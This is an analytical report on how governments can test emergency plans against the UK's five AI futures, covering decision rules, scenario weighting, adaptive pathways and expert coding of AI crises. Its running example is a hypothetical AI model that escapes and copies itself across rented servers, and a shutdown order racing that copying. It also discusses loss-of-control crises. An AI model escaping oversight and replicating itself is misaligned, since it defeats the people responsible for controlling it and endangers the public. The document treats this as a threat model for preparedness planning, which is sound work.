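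They tested this on three water problems: southern Adelaide's water supply, with 72 possible plans and 125 scenarios; the management of Lake Como in Italy; and flood protection on an invented Dutch river. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two rules ranked the pair the same way. The equal-weight average and the regret rule agreed on 89% to 100% of pairs, depending on the case and the objective. The worst-case rule usually agreed with both, except in Adelaide, where it agreed with the average on only 41% of pairs and with the regret rule on 46%.

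Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so the worst-case rule ranked them as equal. Emergency planners would face the same problem if every affordable plan failed completely in Take-Off. The rule would then give officials no reason to prefer a plan that works well in the other four worlds.

These figures come from simulations of water systems, where performance is much easier to measure than in an AI emergency. The pairwise comparison also leaves out Starr's criterion, so it doesn't show how often the share rule would agree with the others.

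Their advice on choosing a rule transfers better. A pass-or-fail rule suits a hard requirement, such as supplying a city with enough water. A regret rule suits a decision-maker who worries about paying for expensive infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. Extreme scenarios deserve more weight when the consequences of failure are more severe. For a plan that protects hospitals and water, this suggests using the share and worst-case rules, with regret as a check on the cost of standby capacity.

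McPhail and colleagues also rank the rules by risk aversion, though they call this ranking subjective. They rank the worst-case and regret rules as highly risk-averse, and the share rule as more so as its standard rises. These labels can mislead. In the example, the regret rule favors the plan with the worse failures, because it guards against choosing wrongly rather than against harm. Raising the share rule's standard from 5 to 6 also favors that plan, because the manual plan's modest passes no longer count.

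Given these differences, reporting several results is safer than choosing one rule and hiding the others. *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) recommends using multiple measures, and finds it particularly informative to show a policy's average separately from the spread of its results. In the example, the spread, measured by standard deviation, is 3.4 points for the shutdown order and 0.6 for the manual plan. A minister who sees "6.6, give or take 3.4" beside "5.0, give or take 0.6" can tell that the shutdown order is better on average but sometimes fails badly, while the manual plan is mediocre but rarely strays far from its average.

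### The dispute over weights

A department that averages a plan's results across futures has to weight each future. If the weights are equal, the average depends on which futures are in the set, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge is "a stance and not neutrality". If the department sets explicit weights, it has to estimate how likely each future is, which is the forecasting problem the method was supposed to avoid.

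The mix of scenarios has already distorted real planning. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats. If every scenario counts equally, terrorism gets 80% of the weight, even though nobody claimed it made up 80% of the danger.

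The same thing can happen with AI worlds. If a foresight team replaced Open Frontier with four slightly different versions of it, all with the same scores, the set would have eight worlds and the manual plan would win on average, by 5.38 to 5.25. Leaving Open Frontier out would tie the plans on the share rule, with each passing in three worlds out of four. Duplicates don't affect the worst-case and regret rules, but a single new extreme world can change the result under either. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which including a few extreme scenarios could lead planners to costly or risky decisions.

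Researchers disagree about how much the mix of scenarios matters in practice. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tested 4,611 ways of controlling pollution in an invented lake. They used 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios, some spread evenly across the possible conditions, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and some running from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the set often changed a plan's robustness value by more than 10%, but for most rules it had little effect on how the plans ranked. If that held generally, officials could worry less about hidden weights, since they would usually choose the same plan whichever set they used.

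Studies of other water systems are less reassuring. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) found that the way analysts sampled scenarios changed how robust water users appeared relative to one another. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that the optimal reservoir designs for Tanzania's Rufiji basin differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios. These differences matter most when decision-makers trust some scenarios more than others, as experts who disagree about Take-Off do. A set of five worlds is also much smaller than the smallest set in the lake study, and each world makes up a fifth of an equal-weight average. The lake result is therefore weak evidence that the composition of a national set doesn't matter.

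Equal weights hide another assumption in this example. The scores apply only if the escape happens, so the weights should reflect how likely each world is given an escape. If pₛ is the probability of world s and qₛ is the probability of an escape in that world, then

weight of world s = pₛqₛ ÷ (the sum of pq over all the worlds)

Suppose the five worlds are equally likely, and the chance of an escape is 1% in Slow Burn, 10% in Open Frontier, 2% in Augmented Growth, 2% in Transformation Economy and 20% in Take-Off. These numbers are also invented, but it is reasonable to expect more escapes in the worlds with the least security. Weighting each world by its chance of an escape gives Take-Off 57% of the weight and Open Frontier 29%. The shutdown order's average then falls from 6.6 to 3.3, and the manual plan has the highest average, at 4.7. Anyone who gives the worlds equal weight in a table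 like this one assumes that a model is as likely to escape in Slow Burn as in Take-Off.

Officials who disagree on a forecast can still calculate which weights would reverse the decision and ask whether anyone believes them. If Open Frontier and Take-Off share their weight equally, and the other three worlds do the same, the manual plan does better on average once Open Frontier and Take-Off together carry more than about 63% of the total weight. Experts who put that combined weight at 70% and 95% disagree a great deal but should choose the same plan. If their estimates fall on both sides of 63%, the choice depends on the forecast, and officials should say so rather than settle the choice by counting worlds.

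### Plans that branch

All four rules choose among plans that already exist. Huang and colleagues found that when the scenarios vary widely, designing for robustness from the start can give significantly different results from designing plans for single futures and then picking the most robust. One way to design for robustness is to let the plan change as the future becomes clearer. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier airport planning experiment in which an adaptive plan did better than a fixed one across a wide range of future demand, but worse across a narrow range.

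Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a method for writing adaptive plans in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They argue that a fixed plan is likely to fail if the real future differs from the ones its designers imagined, even if the plan gives acceptable results in most of those. An adaptive plan commits the government to some actions now and specifies in advance when to switch to others.

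Planners start by defining success. They then find each possible action's "adaptation tipping point", the conditions under which it no longer meets that definition. The date when this happens is the action's "sell-by date", which varies by scenario. The planners link the actions into pathways, so that a new action takes over when the old one stops working, and choose a few pathways to keep open. Finally, they decide which signposts to monitor and set a trigger for each, the value at which someone has to act.

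In the schematic example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then choose from four actions. Two work for the whole century in every scenario. A third fails within about five years. The fourth works in all but one scenario, so choosing it is a reasonable risk only if the government can still switch later.

Haasnoot and colleagues also tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that the current plan would suffice for about 30 years, and that improvements could add roughly 10 more. They also found that an early choice can rule out a later one. If the government protected the area from floods by installing bigger pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra fresh water by raising that level. They made many simplifying assumptions and present the case as a tentative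 test. It shows that planners can draw up such a plan, but doesn't establish that the plan would outperform a fixed one.

The shutdown order also has a tipping point, which comes when a model can copy itself as quickly as officials can notice and act. Suppose exercises show that noticing and acting take 12 hours in total, while tests suggest that a model would need 96 hours to copy itself in 2026 and that this time halves every year. The order then reaches its tipping point in 2029, when the model needs 12 hours. If hospitals and water companies need two years to prepare for manual operation, they have to start in 2027, when the model still needs 48 hours. The trigger for starting should therefore be 48 hours, because waiting until the order fails would leave officials with neither a working shutdown order nor manual operation for two years.

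A government that always had the better plan ready in time would score 10, 6, 9, 9 and 4 across the five worlds, which equals or beats both fixed plans under every rule. But keeping both options open takes money and attention. If this took one point off every score, the branching plan would average 6.6, the same as the shutdown order. It would pass in 80% of worlds, the same as the manual plan, and its largest regret would be only 1. But its worst score would be 3, below the manual plan's 4. It would also fail the minimum standard in Take-Off, even without the deduction, because both of its branches fail there. Better signposts can't fix that, so the government would need another plan for that world.

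Monitoring can also fail. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding and specialist staff, monitoring indicators becomes a periodic check-in that gives no early warning. Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring, and *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* treats who should monitor what, when and for whom as part of designing the plan. For the shutdown order, AI companies would probably hold the best evidence on how fast a model can copy itself, while a ministry would know how long its own orders take, so neither could tell from its own figures that the trigger had been reached.

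The British worlds diverge so late that a signpost based on AI capability might not distinguish Slow Burn from Take-Off in 2027, when preparation for manual operation would have to begin. Signposts based on how widely capable models have spread could give earlier warning of Open Frontier but would help little with Take-Off. When a fallback takes longer to build than the warning is likely to last, it is safer to start building now and use the signposts to decide whether to stop.

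## How many scenarios a plan has to survive

In the example above, the manual plan meets its minimum standard in four of the five UK worlds. Whether that makes it robust depends on how many worlds are in the set and how many the plan must pass. A different team could have written four worlds or nine, and a stricter department could have required the plan to pass in every one.

There seems to be no accepted standard for either number, in official guidance or in the research literature.

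### What official guidance asks for

*The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's manual of foresight methods, comes closest to a rule for which plans pass. It says officials could take forward options that work well in every scenario and should revise those that work in none. If an option works well in only some scenarios, they can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan for circumstances that suit it.

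Many plans will probably fall into that middle group. The toolkit's own example tests three policy options against four scenarios, and none is robust in all four. The best option is rated "robust" in three scenarios and "modify" in one, and there is no rule for deciding whether that is good enough.

The advice for the middle group is also hard to apply to emergencies. Officials can hold an ordinary policy in reserve until the kind of future it suits arrives. The shutdown order, which works in three of the five worlds, is already a reserve plan, but if a model escaped, officials would have only hours to work out which kind of world they were in.

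Even the ratings are ambiguous. In the toolkit, workshop groups rate each policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. The government's blank form, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), has "will not work" instead of "redundant", which means something different. The shutdown order might be redundant in Slow Burn, where models seldom escape, but it fails in Take-Off. A department that wants to count ratings should use the form's wording and record separately whether anyone would need the plan.

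Other guidance, including the instructions for the UK's AI scenarios, doesn't set these numbers either. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) wants scenarios to be plausible, provocative and clear, and to cover multiple futures, but its list of qualities doesn't include a number. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues do give a count, "at least two worlds", but it applies to crises, not plans.

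### Why foresight sets are small

The toolkit's main method combines two uncertainties, each with two outcomes, to produce four scenarios. McPhail and colleagues found that in water planning, sets of written scenarios usually contain three to nine, while computer-generated sets contain roughly 100 to 15,000. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, has five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

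Written scenario sets are small mainly because people have to work through them. The toolkit allows an hour for the testing itself. Testing four plans against five scenarios takes 20 judgements, so a single group would have three minutes for each. Thirty scenarios would take 120 judgements. The toolkit therefore assigns each scenario to a different group, but then every extra scenario needs another group that knows it well enough to judge the plans against it.

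A set of scenarios can also be too small. Foresight practitioners often avoid using three because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, and two easily become a good future and a bad one.

These reasons are sensible, but they are about what a workshop can handle and don't show how much passing the test proves about a plan. The toolkit describes a single stress-testing workshop as "rough and ready" and warns that a complex policy may need several rounds before the results are dependable.

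### What five passes would prove in a random sample

Statistics offers a benchmark. Suppose a computer drew worlds at random from all possible futures, and a plan fails in a share p of those futures. The chance that the plan passes all n worlds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the plan does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Worlds drawn, all passed | Upper bound on the share of futures in which the plan fails |
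|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A plan that passes all five random worlds could therefore still fail in nearly half of all futures. If a plan passes only four of the five, as the manual plan does, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 66%. With one failure allowed, it would take 46 worlds to bring that bound below 10%.

None of these percentages applies to the UK set, because experts and officials chose its scenarios instead of drawing them at random. There is also no known population of futures to draw from, and defining one would require someone to decide how common each kind of future is.

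The benchmark shows that the number of worlds a plan passes, when that number is five, is very little evidence for the plan by itself. If passing all five UK worlds is good evidence, it must be because of which worlds they are.

### Severe worlds and diverse worlds

One severe scenario can stand in for many milder ones. If a shutdown order stops a model that needs 12 hours to copy itself, it will also stop one that needs longer, other things being equal, so the slower cases don't need their own tests. Engineers reason the same way when they test a bridge with more weight than the heaviest traffic they expect.

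This works only if harsher conditions always make the plan do worse, but the manual plan scores higher in Open Frontier than in the calmer Slow Burn. The set also needs one world that is severe in every respect that matters to the plan. No UK world fully combines very fast copying with very many copies, so passing all five would not show that a plan could cope with both at once.

The scenarios should also be diverse, so that a plan isn't tested several times against much the same future. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg describe two common faults in scenario sets. In some sets every scenario stays close to business as usual, and others mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. They propose calculating which scenarios would make a set as diverse as possible. When they applied this method to the emissions storylines of the Intergovernmental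 Panel on Climate Change, they found that the storylines were not as diverse as they could be.

### How far the UK worlds overlap

The office's scores from 1 to 5 allow a crude version of that calculation for the UK set. The distance between two worlds is the sum of the differences between their scores on each of the six axes. It ranges from 0 for identical worlds to 24 for worlds at opposite ends of every axis.

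| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | – | – | – | 8 |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair of scenarios. They have the same score for cooperation and are one point apart on distribution, adoption and labour displacement. Both would test a plan to support people who lose their jobs in nearly the same way. The two scenarios are very different tests of the shutdown order, because they are two points apart on capability and three on security.

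How much the scenarios overlap therefore depends on the plan. The Government Office for Science groups its five worlds into three technological trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The first two trajectories each contain two worlds with equal capability scores and almost the same description of capability. If a plan's success depends only on how capable AI is, the five worlds provide only three different tests. Even if the worlds were random draws, the relevant row of the benchmark table would be the one for three worlds, which gives 63%.

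The paired scenarios are different tests for a plan that also depends on distribution or cooperation. The shutdown order, for example, has different results in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Before counting how many scenarios its plan passes, a department should list the conditions the plan relies on and check how many different combinations of them the scenarios cover.

### Robust Decision Making

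Another approach is to generate far more futures than people could read and let a computer search them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out this method, called Robust Decision Making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, published by the American research organisation RAND.

Analysts and officials first agree on the plans to compare, the conditions they are unsure about, what counts as success, and a model that links them. A computer then runs every plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those conditions. Next, analysts search the results for conditions common to the failures. Officials decide whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about, improve the plan, and run it again. They need to consider likelihood only near the end, and only for the conditions that would make the plan fail.

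The search is called scenario discovery. Groves and Lempert (2007) developed it in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, and Bryant and Lempert (2010) extended it in *Thinking Inside the Box*. The box is a simple rule, such as "the model copies itself in under 24 hours", that marks off a group of futures. One common algorithm starts with one box containing every future and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the futures still in the box.

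Two measures show how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

High coverage means that the rule misses few failures. High density means that it raises few false alarms.

For example, the shutdown order fails if noticing and acting take at least as long as the model takes to copy itself. Suppose the response takes between 0 and 48 hours and copying takes between 0 and 96 hours, with all values equally likely and the two times independent. The order would then fail in about 2,500 of 10,000 such futures.

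| Rule for the box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying takes under 36 hours | 3,750 | 2,344 | 94% | 63% |
| Copying takes under 24 hours | 2,500 | 1,875 | 75% | 75% |
| Copying takes under 24 hours and the response over 24 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 50% | 100% |

The first rule would suit a signpost because it misses few failures. The third rule identifies futures in which the order is certain to fail, so another plan has to be ready for those futures.

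The 25% failure rate is much less informative than it looks because it depends on the analyst's assumptions. Allowing copying times of up to 192 hours would have halved the rate to 12.5% without any change to the plan or its weakness. If the fastest-copying models were also consistently the slowest to stop, the rate would rise to 33%. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* raises this problem for analyses that claim to be neutral because they assign no likelihoods. Such analyses still make assumptions about how far each factor can vary and whether the factors are independent.

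So running thousands of futures doesn't produce a trustworthy pass rate either. It is useful because it shows the conditions under which the plan fails. In this example, those conditions are the same whichever range the analyst picks.

### Experiments on the choice of scenarios

The lake experiment by McPhail and colleagues bears directly on how many scenarios to use. Their model has five uncertain inputs, including how quickly the lake cleans itself. Across 18,000 scenarios, they measured how reliably each plan kept the lake below a critical pollution level, how high phosphorus rose, and the plan's economic value. This gave them about 249 million results.

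Varying the number of scenarios in a set from 20 to 100 made relatively little difference, and how the scenarios were spread out mattered more. Sets clustered around four contrasting futures gave robustness values that differed most from those of the other sets, because the clusters could miss whole levels of performance. The problem was worst for reliability and phosphorus, since the lake can tip suddenly into a polluted state. The sets agreed more closely on economic value, which changes smoothly.

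A national foresight set resembles a clustered set with only one scenario in each cluster. The shutdown order also has a tipping point. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that five contrasting scenarios could miss the conditions under which a plan like this fails, and that adding similar scenarios would not help much.

The ranking of the lake plans changed much less than their robustness values. Suppose a new set of worlds lowers one plan's pass rate from 80% to 70% and its rival's from 60% to 50%. The first plan is still better, but it no longer meets an 80% threshold. This suggests that comparing the robustness of plans is more reliable than judging whether one plan is robust enough, because that judgment depends more on which worlds are chosen. The evidence comes from one simplified lake, and McPhail and colleagues expect the specific results to vary from case to case.

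Other researchers have looked for small sets of scenarios that keep most of the information in a large one. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) uses an optimisation method to choose, from the many scenarios a simulation can generate, a few that expose a policy's weaknesses and differ from one another. *An active learning approach for identifying the smallest subset of informative scenarios for robust planning under deep uncertainty* (Giudici and colleagues, 2020) uses machine learning to find the smallest group of scenarios adequate for designing a robust plan.

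A department that has time for only three of the UK worlds can use the same idea to choose them. If it wants the closest two to be as far apart as possible, it would choose Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, which are all at least 12 apart in the table of distances. These three also happen to include both worlds where the shutdown order fails, Open Frontier and Take-Off, and one where it works, Augmented Growth. The three worlds the health department kept include the closest pair in the whole set and only one of the two worlds where the order fails.

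However, choosing worlds this way makes the pass rate meaningless, because a set chosen to find weaknesses isn't a fair sample of the future. The selection deliberately favoured worlds that break the order, so the order passes only one of these three worlds, compared with three in the full set.

### Testing a plan that nobody can simulate

Mengesha proposes Robust Decision Making for the governance of frontier AI. The method needs a model that calculates how each plan performs in each future. The lake researchers could rely on established equations for pollution, but there is no agreed model of an AI emergency. If an analyst ran the shutdown order through a thousand AI futures, the results would mostly depend on a few guesses about companies, ministries and foreign governments, and the coverage and density figures would be no better than those guesses.

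Planners can still model small parts of a plan, such as the race between copying and response. Exercises and tests of AI models could measure how long each takes. The legal reach of a British order is much harder to model, so people have to judge it case by case.

Planners can also search for breaking conditions without a computer. Six worlds would test the shutdown order's four assumptions fairly thoroughly: one where all four hold, four where a different one fails each time, and one where all four fail. The UK set supplies two of these. All four assumptions hold in Slow Burn, and the main problem in Open Frontier is too many copies. In Take-Off, speed and legal reach fail together, so planners can't use it to tell whether fixing only one would be enough.

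A department could write the missing worlds as one-paragraph variants of the existing ones. For example, a variant could keep everything in Slow Burn but put the rented machines in a country that ignores British requests. If the plan fails in a variant, the department can identify the particular repair it needs. The five national worlds remain useful as a common baseline and for checking whether a combination of conditions is believable.

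The choice of scenarios affects the test result, so the department that wrote a plan should not be the only one choosing them. Mengesha suggests that an independent technical panel with rotating members should set the scenario library for the proposed registry of response plans, and that the library should be updated with lessons from drills and real incidents.

Under a fixed pass mark, all failures would still count equally. A plan that fails only in Slow Burn and a plan that fails only in Take-Off both score four out of five, but an escape is far more likely in Take-Off and would probably do more harm there. A department would do better to state the conditions in which each plan fails and which other plan, if any, covers those conditions.

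## Expert coding of AI crises and policies against five futures

Nobody can simulate a whole AI emergency, so people have to judge how one would unfold. In expert coding, they do this by applying written definitions and recording a score for every case. Two teams have tried it on AI futures. Mengesha and colleagues coded which crises could happen in each of the five UK worlds. In *AI Preparedness* (2026), staff of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scored policy options for Europe against five futures of their own. Neither team tested a contingency plan, but a department that wants to test one can borrow a good deal from both.

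### A library of crises

Mengesha argued earlier that AI safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond when prevention fails. Everyone benefits a little from that capacity while a few organisations bear the cost, so too few invest in it. The later pilot is an attempt to list what the missing capacity would consist of.

The team started from published crises in four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class it chose three axes with two ends each.

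| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI capability | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not improved itself recursively |
| Power concentration | Somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | The actor has authority to use the AI this way or lacks it | The AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological | Intended or unintended | With or without authority | Few or many hold the capability |
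| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Few or many hold the capability | The AI acts alone or a human approves |

"Recursively" means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

Three two-valued axes give eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a crisis to fit each one. Four full classes would make 32 crises, but the compatibility test covers 29, and elsewhere the team says its library has 28. The difference between the two counts matters little, since one crisis changes a percentage by only about 3.5 points.

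Sampling this way guards against filling the library with only the crises people already worry about, because combinations with no crisis are easy to spot. But the library varies only along the six axes the team picked. None of them describes whether other states help or how quickly the crisis unfolds, and the shutdown order depends on both.

Two further choices bias the library. The team preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because their start is easier to identify. This tends to leave out slow harms, such as the gradual loss of human influence over decisions in Transformation Economy. When several crises fitted the same combination, the team also chose the most severe one. This is reasonable for emergency planning, but it means that percentages calculated from the library don't estimate the share of crises a government is likely to face.

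### Rating what a government can do

The team defines a capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "compute" means cutting off computing power, and the shutdown order is one plan for doing that. The full list has 65 capabilities.

A rater takes one capability and one crisis and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- Applicable: does the crisis create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
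- Deployable: could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could realistically take its place?

A "no" on the second gate means that a government has to build the capability before the crisis, and it does not count against the capability.

The rater also scores effectiveness and externalities, meaning the harm done by the response itself, from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from negligible, where the outcome is the same as if nobody had acted, through partial to major, where the action changes the course of the crisis. Externalities run from low, where the response takes only money and effort, through significant to severe, where the damage lasts for years after the measure ends or falls on people who faced little of the original risk. Separate scores are sensible because a broad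 shutdown in Transformation Economy could be both highly effective and highly damaging, which a single score would hide.

Raters write down their interpretation, assumptions and doubts as well as their scores. Those notes may be more useful to a plan's owner than the scores.

### When in the crisis to judge

An order that stops a model on the first day of a crisis may be useless on the fourth, so a rating needs to specify a time. Mengesha and colleagues have raters divide each crisis into a series of moments and work forward from the earliest. At each moment, raters ask whether the crisis has created a need for the action, whether a well-meaning government with the capability would know about the need and agree to act, and whether the action could reach its target. They score effectiveness, necessity and externalities at the first moment when all three answers are yes.

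An invented timeline for the escape to rented computers shows how this works.

| Time since escape | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | One copy runs on a rented server, and nobody has noticed |
| 12 hours | The developer notices and tells the ministry |
| 24 hours | Copies run with two known providers |
| 72 hours | Copies run with dozens of providers in many countries |

A shutdown order is needed from the start, but the government does not know about the crisis until hour 12. It then has a reason to act and a provider to call, so the rater judges the order as of hour 12 and might well score its effect as major.

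Raters assess the deployable gate at a later moment, the last one before the capability would become less effective or more harmful. Here the order still works at 24 hours but has largely failed by 72. Raters therefore ask whether a government with no shutdown power could create one and use it within 24 hours. It almost certainly couldn't, so the rater answers no.

The order's rating depends heavily on the 12 hours. If the developer had noticed only on the third day, the same order in the same crisis would have scored "negligible" or failed the reach test. By the team's convention, raters assume that any capability that would enable the one being rated is missing, and that those that take over afterwards are in place. When judging the shutdown order, they therefore have to rely on the developer's report rather than assume that the state has its own monitoring.

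That convention makes ratings of single capabilities easier to compare, but it is less suitable for a plan, because a plan's later steps must actually exist. The timing rule is also generous. It assumes the government acts as soon as it knows and agrees, but ministries also need time to get the right legal advice.

### Five decision rules

A completed matrix alone doesn't determine what a government should buy, so Mengesha and colleagues offer five rules for interpreting it. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of crises that meet that rule's conditions.

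| Rule | A crisis counts in a capability's favour if the capability has… |
|---|---|
| No-regret | at least a partial effect, and side effects short of severe |
| Decisive-only | a major effect, and side effects short of severe |
| Do-no-harm | at least a partial effect, at the cost of money and effort only |
| Load-bearing | at least a partial effect, and no substitute |
| Worst-case | at least a partial effect and no substitute, in a crisis rated existential |

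The rules' names are misleading for anyone who knows decision theory. The team also calls the load-bearing rule "minimax", but it doesn't compare worst outcomes. "No-regret" doesn't compare a capability with the best alternative, as Savage's regret does. None of the five rules includes price. A capability that costs billions and one that costs a few salaries get the same rating for externalities if neither harms anyone else.

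Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking in the pilot. Institutional mobilisation and joint international action came at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployed AI systems led with 32% of crises and institutional mobilisation fell to 4%, since coordination helps in many crises but only a little.

The team suggests that if the agreement holds up, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement comes from how the rules are defined. Every crisis that counts under decisive-only or do-no-harm also counts under no-regret, and every crisis that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. Rules that share so many conditions will tend to rank capabilities alike, whatever the ratings. A tougher check would add a rule that includes price, or one that compares each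 capability with the next best way of doing the same job.

### Thirteen of 65 capabilities

The ratings cover 13 of the 65 capabilities, and none was rated more than twice. Across 28 crises, that makes 364 of 1,820 capability-crisis pairs. The researchers did the rating themselves and also tried a language model as an additional rater. They describe the collection as "arguably underpowered and limited" and treat the specific ranking as tentative.

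Some of the patterns are still worth following up. For 12 of the 13 capabilities, a government would usually have to prepare in advance. The gap between what the crises required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biological and 36% for cyber threats. That seems plausible, since health agencies and cyber response teams already exist, but there is no established service for recapturing an AI model.

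Loss-of-control crises also needed many capabilities at once, in some cases 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. A department could therefore fund 11 of those 12 and still have no working response. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of being ready and working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

That finding depends on raters being right that no substitute would work, which is hard to know about measures no state has used. Mengesha and colleagues concede that such ratings are informed guesses and reflect the raters' prior beliefs. At the other extreme, a crisis called "Winning the AGI Race" had no indispensable capability. The team interprets this as either a gap in its list of capabilities or a sign that the problem falls outside emergency response.

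### Crises against worlds

The compatibility test is separate and leaves out the capabilities. It pairs 29 crises with each of the five UK worlds and scores the 145 pairs as 1, 0.5 (possible only in a weakened variant) or 0.

Every crisis could occur in at least two worlds. Slow Burn was the only world that suppressed most of the 29 crises in the library, scoring 14%. If that score is the share of crises that could occur there, about four could. If it is an average that includes half marks, as many as eight could occur in weakened form.

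The team infers from this first-pass coding that the demand for response capabilities is "no-regret". Here the term means that a need appears in more than one future, whereas in the decision rules it meant that a capability helps in a crisis without doing severe harm.

### From "can occur" to "no-regret"

The capability ratings are not specific to any of the five worlds. A rater who scores joint international action as effective in a cyber crisis judges the crisis as described, without considering whether it happens in Augmented Growth or Take-Off.

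This is a serious gap for joint international action, which ranks near the top of the pilot. On the UK scale, global cooperation scores 1 in both Take-Off and Transformation Economy and 2 in Open Frontier. Mengesha and colleagues say that their crises fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so the capability that looks most widely useful is hardest to use in the scenario that suits the crises best. It would still have some value there, because the Government Office for Science's scenario has the United States giving its Five Eyes partners limited access to the leading systems, which keeps some channel open between allies. But somebody has to judge how much joint action could achieve, because the compatibility scores don't include that judgement.

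The threshold of two worlds out of five has no derivation either. It is also easy to reach in this set, because four of the five worlds form two pairs with nearly the same AI capability. A crisis that depends mainly on what AI can do will usually occur in both worlds of a pair or in neither, so a count of two may reflect one technological future that the Government Office for Science described twice. A stricter threshold would change the headline result completely. At most a handful of crises could occur in all five worlds, because only a handful can occur in Slow Burn.

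Crises that need something found only in Take-Off, most obviously recursive self-improvement, are the most likely to miss even the low threshold. According to the Government Office for Science, AI speeds up AI research in Slow Burn and Open Frontier without fully automating it. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI automates a large share of the research, but with diminishing returns. Automated research sets off rapid recursive improvement only in Take-Off.

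Half the combinations in the loss-of-control class assume that recursive self-improvement has taken place. If the team wrote a crisis for every combination, four crises depend on it. On a strict reading, each of the four could happen as narrated in only one world, and would need a half mark in another to count as possible in two. If half marks didn't count, the share of crises possible in at least two worlds would fall from 100% to at most 86% (25 of 29).

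A coder could defend the half marks, because AI that does most of the research, even with diminishing returns, has gone some way towards improving itself. But the weaker crisis may need a different response. If an ordinary security team can stop the weaker AI, its half mark supports spending on ordinary security teams and is little evidence of the need for whatever would stop the stronger AI.

The result also rests on coders whose agreement nobody has measured. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving raters overlapping cases and checking how far they agree, but report no such figure for the compatibility coding. Raw agreement would not be enough, because two coders who both tick "possible" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

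kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each judge 70% of the 145 pairs possible and the rest impossible. They would agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 79%, kappa is 0.5, meaning they achieved only half of the possible improvement on chance. With that much disagreement, a claim about every crisis is fragile, because changing one judgment is enough to make it false if a crisis was judged possible in only two worlds.

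The coding does support the team's more modest claim that ministers can't dismiss these crises as outside the futures their own government considers plausible. This is useful when planning for a new kind of emergency, because officials often reject plans whose premise they regard as science fiction.

Some of the team's recommendations may deserve the "no-regret" label anyway, because they cost very little. The team proposes naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would be available in an emergency. A government that took these steps would lose little money in Slow Burn.

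### What a full test of a plan would add

The pilot has one matrix of capabilities and crises and another of crises and worlds, but it never combines them. A test of a plan must combine all three, with a named plan in place of a general capability.

| Question | In the pilot | In a full test |
|---|---|---|
| Can the crisis happen in this world? | Coded 1, 0.5 or 0 | The same, with each weakened variant written out and at least two independent coders |
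| Does the response work? | Judged for the crisis, without a world | Judged for the crisis in each world |
| Who responds? | A generally competent government | A named department with its present powers and staff |
| What is judged? | One capability at a time | The whole chain from detection to recovery |
| When does it act? | As soon as a well-meaning government would | After the delays that exercises have measured |
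| What counts as a pass? | At least two worlds, for crises | A standard set before anyone scores |

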